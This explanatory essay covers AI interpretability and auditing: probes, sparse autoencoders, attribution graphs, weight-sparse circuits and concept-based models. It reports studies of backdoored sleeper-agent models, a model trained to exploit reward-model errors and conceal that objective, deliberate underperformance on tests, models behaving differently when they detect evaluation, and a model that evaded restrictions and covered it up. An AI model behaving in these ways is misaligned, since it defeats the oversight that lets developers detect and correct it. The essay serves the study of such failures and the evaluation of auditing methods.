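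By the same reasoning, Ana or her loan officer could probably spot a missed payment recorded by mistake, but they would find it harder to tell whether 20 points was a reasonable penalty for a real one.

### Do data scientists find the faults?

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a bank's validator may have weeks to examine a whole model and its data, and she doesn't have to decide any particular case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did similar work on a small scale in the apartment study. They read their own formula, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that flaw. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Being able to see the formula helped them find the flaw, although it hindered the participants who used the model to price apartments.

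The closest thing to a test of validators is *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study of people who build models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an explainable boosting machine, and five had boosted trees with SHAP. The researchers had planted four problems in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to them. Any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem.

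| Planted problem | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, as two variables | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

That is 11 successes in 44 chances. They did better on two other questions that relied less on reading the charts. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight saw that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model.

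The false ages produced an obvious spike at age 38 in the charts. One participant using the additive model saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A chart can help readers catch a fault only if they investigate odd patterns, as the pneumonia team did with the asthma rule.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half of them using each tool. Those with the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly and found the work less demanding. Some participants in each group saw charts with scrambled labels, which made the least important variables appear the most important. The scrambled labels made people doubt the model, and those with the additive model doubted it more than those with SHAP.

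This is some of the most direct evidence that a readable model helps reviewers more than one explained afterwards. But the tools also displayed their results differently, so the additive model's advantage may partly reflect better charts, and one of the researchers, Caruana, had helped develop such models.

The extra doubt also had little effect on what people said they would do. Few participants mentioned a specific suspicion, and about two thirds rated the model as ready for use. Scrambling the labels did not significantly change those ratings. Fewer than 6 percent could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, which suggests that a bank would benefit from choosing its validators carefully.

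The survey took about 44 minutes, and participants couldn't explore the data themselves. Real reviews also involve more than one person. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, a 2020 interview study of people who work with models in industry, found that they often used interpretability to explain a model to colleagues and build trust with them. A colleague who knows the subject may catch what a data scientist misses, but shared trust can make a team less critical.

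Other studies of professionals have mostly examined how they use the tools. *Gamut* found that data scientists interpret models for different reasons and often had to choose between a simple explanation and a complete one. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), seven data scientists looked for surprising patterns in an additive model of loan defaults and practised editing its curves. The study tested the editing software and had too few participants to show how often such reviewers find faults.

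None of these studies gave independent validators several weeks to examine a readable model or an explained black box and then counted the faults they found. Case studies such as the pneumonia project show that reading a model can reveal a serious fault, but not how often it does or how many faults reviewers miss. Researchers have begun to run contests closer to a validator's job, in which teams search a language model for a fault that someone else planted.

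## What have researchers caught by examining trained language models from the inside?

A team looking for a planted fault in a language model can't start by reading a list of variables, as Ana's validator would, because the model's internal numbers have no names. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. It recalculates the list in dozens of successive layers and uses the last version to calculate how likely each possible next token is.

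Nor does each number stand for one thing. A network can represent more concepts than it has positions in the list, because each concept can have its own pattern across many positions. Suppose a toy network has only two positions, or units, and three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sarcasm | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A reader who sees −0.5 in unit 1 can't tell football from sarcasm without looking at unit 2. A text about both loans and football would produce the sum of their patterns, (0.5, 0.87), which is the opposite of the sarcasm pattern. The arrangement still works for a large network because most texts involve only a few of the many concepts it can represent. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and each pattern a direction.

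Most methods for reading a network look for directions that represent concepts. Henry (2026) says in *Whatever the Odds* that his own tools depend on concepts being represented this way, and that researchers will need something else if this is no longer true of far more capable models.

### Probes: looking for a known concept

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect texts with and without some property, record the activations h at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is high when the property is present. The probe is much like a scorecard with activations as its variables. In the toy network, a probe with weights of −0.5 and 0.87 scores football at 1 and each of the other concepts at −0.5.

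In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested whether a probe could detect "sleeper agents", models they had trained to turn harmful when a cue appeared in the prompt. They built the probe from the difference between a model's internal activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a general question about doing something dangerous. The probe separated harmful cases from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.99, even though the researchers built it without any information about the cue. They warned that a harmful aim that arose naturally in training might be harder to detect than one they had trained in deliberately.

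*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that probes typically err by finding information that the model contains but doesn't use. A probe might detect an applicant's sex from the style of her letter even if the model's advice never depends on it. An auditor can check by weakening the direction the probe found inside the model and seeing whether the advice changes.

A second problem is that when deception is rare, most of the conversations a probe flags can be honest. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 90 percent of deceptive conversations and 1 percent of honest ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 deceptive and about 10,000 honest ones, so staff would read more than 100 transcripts for each real case.

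### Sparse autoencoders: making a dictionary

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to suspect the fault first. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, dᵢ is its direction, c is a constant, and ĥ is the rebuilt list of activations. Training minimises

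|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term measures what the rewriting loses. The second is the same kind of penalty that keeps a LASSO scorecard short, and it leaves most features at zero for any given token. People, or another language model, then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label such as "legal contracts".

The method can go wrong at each of these steps. The dictionary doesn't capture the difference between h and ĥ, and a fault could lie there. A label is a guess based on the strongest examples, and may not fit the weaker ones. David Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a feature which seems to mean "begins with S" can stay at zero for some words that do, because a more specific feature has absorbed them. An overseer who relied on that feature would miss those words without any sign that something was wrong.

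### Attribution graphs: tracing one answer

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for graphing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. They train a substitute for part of the network, built from sparse features, and run one prompt through it. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The strongest links form a proposed circuit for that prompt.

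In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This replacement test provides much stronger evidence than a heat map does.

But the substitute's most likely next token matched the real model's for only about half of the prompts in a varied test set. The graph groups whatever the substitute leaves unexplained into "error" nodes. It also takes as given which earlier words the model drew on, so it can't explain why the model used those words. The researchers said they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao and colleagues add that experiments of this kind produce very detailed findings that are hard to combine into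 an account of the whole model. Such findings can accurately explain one answer while covering almost none of the model's behaviour.

### A planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic exercise that tested whether people could use such tools to find an objective they didn't know about. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where the grading was wrong. The training text included fictional research on 52 such errors, for example giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit even errors it had read about but never practised exploiting. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective.

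Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

The three successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The data search probably contributed most, because the fictional research contained the answer in plain terms. Sparse autoencoders helped the teams decide what to look for. The exercise can't show how much access to the model's internals and access to the training data each contributed, since the fourth team had neither. In a follow-up, the researchers showed that sparse autoencoder features could point to the objective without the training data, but by then they knew what they were looking for.

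If a model developed an aim by accident, there would be no documents describing it. A bank's validator can usually get the data used to build a credit model, but an outside auditor of a language model seldom can get its training data, and if she did, she would have trillions of words to search. Her position is closest to that of the fourth team, which failed.

Investigators did worse in a later exercise. Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave a team several models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case in which prompting alone was not enough. Internal methods looked more promising, but the team still couldn't reliably tell which models these were.

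### Internal tools against plain questioning

Exercises with human teams are slow, and people who already know the answer can't repeat them. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 56 altered versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI agent investigate them. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving users false citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

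The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess when asked, using a weaker and a stronger method, which made 56 versions in total. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It could always chat with the altered model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It ended each attempt by listing ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of altered model and tool.

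| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer has to start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

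The three best tools work without access to the model's activations. In each, an assistant model writes many inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Without that assistant, the same three techniques did no better than chat, because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

The five internal tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from demonstrations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. No tool of either kind helped much with the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Average success in that group was 22.2 percent.

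Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they made a large difference in one case. The agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which autoencoder features were active. Several of these features concerned AI governance, so the agent asked about policy until the bias appeared. Two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts each, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, succeeded in 14. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. Making that model write the user's next message worked almost every time, because it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

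Sometimes the agent saw the evidence but drew no conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The data scientist who saw the false spike at age 38 and decided it made sense had failed in a similar way. Other tools created false leads. Models with activations pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

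The benchmark may underrate internal tools, since a more capable agent might use them better. But planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from the inside. Other research has found that narrow training of this kind leaves a small, readable trace in the activations, and a fault that developed gradually might not leave one.

All 56 models also had a flaw to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model. An overseer with ten guesses about a real model would have to check each one without knowing whether any was right. The earlier tests with planted hospital tags suggest that false alarms matter, because the maps from sound networks in those tests also seemed to show a flaw.

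### The case against sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders had shown weaknesses before 2026. In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training examples. Probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team decided to make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

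Kenny Peng and colleagues defended sparse autoencoders later in 2025, arguing that they are for discovering concepts nobody has thought of and that a probe will usually be better once the concept is known. This is a fair reply to the DeepMind result, and the bias against AI regulation is an example in its favour. But AuditBench tested discovery, and the method seldom helped.

A more basic objection is that the features sparse autoencoders find might not be the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9 percent of the true features. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real features.

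They then used activations from real language models to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the network at random values. Adebayo and colleagues had run a similar check by scrambling an image network's weights to see whether its heat maps would change.

| Measure (higher is better) | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
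| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Random" overstates the contrast, because training still adjusted the rest of each network, which may have learned enough from the activations to do well with arbitrary directions. The comparison shows that users can't judge whether a dictionary is good from these three scores, and developers had relied on scores like them to claim progress. It can't show that a particular trained feature is meaningless.

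In practice, an overseer can treat a feature as a lead and check it against the model's behaviour. The agent that found the bias against AI regulation didn't have to trust the sparse autoencoder, because it could ask the model about policy and read the answers. This works when someone can trigger a fault once she suspects it, but less well when an unintended aim affects behaviour only in situations no tester can reproduce.

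### Inspection before release

Developers now use these methods on models they are about to release and report some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. One of the most useful findings is that a model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in use, and its output may not show that it has detected the test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports about the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated behavioural tests, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made.

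| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for test awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anyone who read only the transcripts would miss the cases in which the model didn't mention the test. The result also makes the behavioural tests less informative, since good conduct in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. But cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might act more carefully, or it might act more recklessly because it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

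Developers can measure how a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behavior. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented being in a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Ordinary tests could not have revealed this effect, because they can't switch that recognition off.

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes got around restrictions and covered up what they had done, according to the system card Anthropic published earlier in 2026. Testers had already caught this behaviour from outside when Anthropic's researchers looked at the activations from some of these episodes. The researchers found active features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion, which mainly helped them judge whether the behaviour was an accident. But a feature's label alone can't settle what the model was aiming at, because a "concealment"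 feature could be active when the model is only processing the idea, for example while considering a rule against concealment.

The same investigation found that features for positive emotions made the model act impulsively and deliberate less, according to *Overview*, an outside summary of the card. The behavioural audit, which covered 2,300 sessions and about 30 measures, could count reckless actions but couldn't have identified these features as one of their causes.

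In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on bad advice in narrow subjects and found that some became malicious in general. Using a sparse autoencoder, they identified a feature associated with morally questionable characters that became more active as this happened. With some mixtures of good and bad training data, the feature was already more active when the behavioural test still found nothing wrong. However, the researchers had produced the fault deliberately, so they knew which models to compare.

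### What a clean inspection is worth

Henry quotes Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Misalignment here means aims that conflict with what the developer intended. The success rates from AuditBench give an idea of how little. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and she never mistakes a sound model for a faulty one. If her method finds 22 percent of faults, as in the hardest group, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8 percent:

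(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08

With the 87 percent that the best prompting tool achieved on the easiest group, the chance falls to about 1.5 percent, but she doesn't know which group a new model resembles. A fault that she finds and confirms by experiment is worth far more, whatever the method's average success rate.

Developers have to argue that a fault is absent, which is harder than showing that one is present. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they make a stronger case if they could fail for different reasons.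 But the record of earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models worked, so a fault that current methods can't detect could weaken more than one argument. The report acknowledges, as one of its limitations, that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

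METR's review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas a bank's validator would expect to test the model herself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

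## Can language models be built so that their workings are readable?

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to search for readable parts in networks trained only to perform well. Two teams have tried changing the training instead. Researchers at OpenAI removed almost all of a network's connections, and the company Guide Labs trained a network to express its output as a sum of concepts, many of which have names.

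### Removing the connections

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron has thousands of connections, so the network can spread one concept across many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by leaving each neuron with only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, which removes those connections. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

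The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tests, each offering two possible next tokens. For each test, a pruning procedure looks for the circuit, the small part of the network that does the job. It gives every neuron and internal channel an on-off switch. Switching a part off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it can't respond to the input. The procedure minimises

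error on the test + λ × number of parts left on

where λ is the weight on keeping the circuit small. The researchers compared the smallest circuits that reached a given error, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 percent.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller, on average, than circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well. To check that the circuits mattered, the researchers froze parts of the network. A circuit could still do its task with everything else frozen, and the network did the task badly with only the circuit frozen.

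The simplest published example decides whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections, and works like this:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in an early layer becomes positive for either kind of mark. A second neuron becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
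3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position.
4. A positive signal makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

This account covers every prompt in the test, while an attribution graph explains one prompt at a time. The account took a researcher about a day to produce. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them this way.

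### A failure predicted from a circuit

In another test, the model must close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the model closes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.15:

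| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested, short | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Nested, long | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat, after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would make mistakes on a code comment with stray brackets and on long nested lists. It made both mistakes, even when the whole network was running. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

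Nobody had planted this shortcut in the model. The average number of brackets per token indicates nesting well enough in short lists, but not in long ones. Someone could have found the mistake by testing longer lists, without any access to the model's internals, but the researchers learned from the circuit which test to run and why the model would fail it.

The method is less promising for finding faults that nobody suspects, because pruning starts with a task that someone has chosen. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out components with more than 1,200 other connections. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

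### Can pruning mislead?

A weight-sparse network is readable by design, but researchers find its circuits by pruning it after training, so the circuits can be unfaithful like any other post hoc explanation. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits for two of the three tasks, and a weaker, less consistent advantage for the third. Drori also found several ways the circuits misrepresented the models.

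In one check, he used the pruning procedure to look for a circuit that does an absurd task, predicting "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. It found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. Switching off parts of a network can apparently create a behaviour that the whole network doesn't have.

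In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, or the one that doesn't match the second. When both people were the same sex, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, so it can't have relied on the second method alone. But many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences. An overseer who read one of these circuits would have reported a shortcut that the model didn't depend on.

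Drori mostly froze the unused parts at zero, and he acknowledges that freezing them at their averages, as OpenAI did, may give more faithful circuits. He criticizes the pruning, not sparse training. The bracket result has stronger support than a circuit diagram alone would provide, because the researchers confirmed its prediction on the full network.

### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from a single weight, so they don't have to choose a task. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those tokens. One weight, for example, affects predictions at the Python keywords "import" and "from".

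They then test the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should recover at least 75 percent of the lost accuracy, and restoring it everywhere else should recover no more than 25 percent. These are the shares of nonzero weights with rules that passed reliably:

| Model | Type | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
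| Drori's story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general model | Dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, at least 85 percent of the surviving weights had no reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of those weights may have meanings the rules couldn't express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so a validator with a full list of rules would still have to work out how the weights combine.

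### The price of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of equal ability. Much of the difference arises because AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. Better software could reduce the extra computing power needed, but the OpenAI team expects that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

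The team has also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large language models have billions. Widening a sparse network without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its readability. Allowing more nonzero weights improved its predictions but made its circuits larger.

Leo Gao, who led the work, doesn't see it mainly as a way to build products. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he says the team accepts a "terrible cost" to get clean circuits. One hope is that circuits found in small sparse models will also turn up in large dense ones, as the bracket mistake did.

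The researchers have also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers.

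A bridge turns the sparse model into a post hoc explanation of the dense one, so the explanation must still be tested for faithfulness. Other researchers are trying to trace circuits in dense models without a sparse copy. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that ordinary neurons can describe a dense model's computation about as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do. If this holds widely, dense models may already have some of the readability that sparse training provides.

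### Making the output a sum of concepts

The email classifier that Bogani and colleagues tested had a concept bottleneck of six named variables. Six variables can't capture everything a model needs to write a paragraph, and a strict bottleneck discards whatever they don't capture. In their survey of readable language models, Gao and colleagues (a different Gao) describe hybrid designs that add a side channel to carry the remaining information. Designers of these models give up some readability for better performance.

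Guide Labs used a hybrid design for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, 33,732 named concepts and about 101,000 unnamed ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which describes the model, comes from the same company, so its authors have a commercial interest in the results. Its senior author, Julius Adebayo, also led the experiments showing that heat maps often fail to reveal planted faults.

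The concept names came from another language model. It tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and the language model then named each cluster. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to mark which concepts appear in each passage of Steerling's training text, and Steerling learned to predict both the text and those marks.

Most of Steerling is an ordinary network that turns the text into a list of activations, h. A concept layer then splits h into parts before the model scores each possible next token y:

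score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the strength of named concept i, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ is its direction. The unnamed concepts have strengths uⱼ and directions Uⱼ. W_y is the list of weights for token y, and the remainder, ε, is the part of h that the concepts do not account for. In the later versions, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

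The formula looks like an additive model, and an overseer can check the sum just as Ana could check her scorecard. But the sum is exact because Guide Labs defines the remainder, ε, as the difference between the score and what the concepts contribute. Anyone could write the last step of an ordinary model in the same form, using arbitrary concepts and a large remainder. Turning down a concept in Steerling changes the score only if ε stays fixed, because a recalculated ε would make up the difference.

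The test is therefore how much the model relies on the concepts. Guide Labs encourages the model to use them by randomly deleting part of the remainder during training, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later. The team also considered removing the remainder entirely, so that everything would pass through the concepts, but performance suffered too much.

### How much of a prediction has a name?

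Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 87.6 percent before instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts an overseer can read by name. Someone has to study examples to guess what an unnamed concept means, as with an unlabelled sparse autoencoder feature.

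The figure also compares absolute sizes, so it can hide parts that cancel. Suppose these are the contributions to the scores for two possible next words in a letter to Ana:

| Next word | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "declined" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 87.5% |
| "approved" | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 87.5% |

The remainder supplies an eighth of the score for "declined" but half of the score for "approved", where the named and unnamed concepts mostly cancel. The named concepts add 2.0 to both words, so in this example they can't explain why the model scores "declined" higher. The whole difference comes from the unnamed concepts. To judge a real decision, an overseer would need to see how much the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder each contribute to the scores of the words that matter.

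She would also want to know where the concept strengths came from. If the largest contribution to "declined" came from a concept called "credit risk", the formula would show the size of that contribution but not which facts about Ana raised it. The ordinary network computes those strengths, and the concept layer makes up only about 4 percent of the model's parameters. The "external risk estimate" in the home-equity models had the same problem. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says its guarantees cover specific questions about an output, not every neuron.

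### When a concept means more than its name

Concept leakage occurs when a named variable also carries information beyond what its name describes. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender.

Suppose a model scores letters from loan applicants, and each unit of the concept "sports" adds 2 points to the score for approval. A man and a woman write the same sentence about coaching a hockey team. The network gives the concept a strength of 0.8 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, because it has detected the writer's gender from the rest of the letter. "Sports" then adds 1.6 points to his score and 1.0 to hers. Both numbers in the explanation are correct, but a validator would attribute the gap to enthusiasm for hockey when it is due to gender.

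Training can cause this leakage because a concept that carries extra information may help the model predict text. Guide Labs tries to prevent it by sometimes replacing the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels, so that the rest of the model learns to use the concepts as labelled. It made this replacement every time at first, about half the time by the end of the main training run, and never by the end of the next stage. The labels have to be phased out because none are available when the model is in use, but phasing them out brings back the pressure that causes leakage.

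Guide Labs' four measures of interpretability would not reliably expose the leak in the hockey example, because the "sports" concept could score well on all of them. They assess whether the model detects labelled concepts, whether named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much the concepts contribute to the output, and whether each concept's direction favours words that fit its name. An auditor could find the leak by changing only the writer's gender in a set of letters and checking whether the strength of "sports" changes, but she would have to suspect gender first, as she would with a black box.

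### Five conditions

Guide Labs proposes five conditions that an explanation must meet before a model counts as inherently interpretable. The table compares them with what the company reports about Steerling:

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence for Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation help compute the output | The concept layer feeds the output scores, along with the remainder |
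| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes a variable, within a stated tolerance | Exact for a change in the concept layer, if the remainder stays fixed |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for such changes | True for hidden words from the start; concept changes needed extra training |
| Interpretation | Each name correctly describes its variable | An AI judge gave an average of 3.77 out of 5 |
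| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction | 87.6%, including unnamed concepts |

Ana's scorecard meets all five, since its variables measure what their names describe and account for the whole score. The evidence for interpretation is weaker for Steerling. In a small study, people saw the words most typical of passages carrying each concept label. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses and called the words incoherent in 17 percent. They also rated the AI-written names slightly higher than names other people had written. But the words came from the labelled training text, so the study can't show what Steerling's own variables encode.

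Validity addresses a weakness of SHAP and similar methods, which can run a model on combinations of inputs it has never seen. Steerling was trained to generate text by filling in hidden words, so a missing word is a normal input for it. This gives explanations that compare a word's presence with its absence a sounder basis. But Steerling still calculates them with Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

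Changing a concept was harder than hiding a word. Near the end of the main training run, researchers tried to steer the model towards particular subjects by adding concept directions to its activations. About a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they steered, and the writing got worse. Asking for the subject in the prompt scored 1.16 out of 2 overall, compared with 1.02 for steering. Steering's score rose to 1.15 after training taught the model to respond to such changes. So overseers can't assume that the named directions developers build into a model will work as controls.

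### What did readability cost Steerling?

The paper describes Steerling as within about 10 percent of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the average scores for the models that it tested both before and after instruction training:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
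| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

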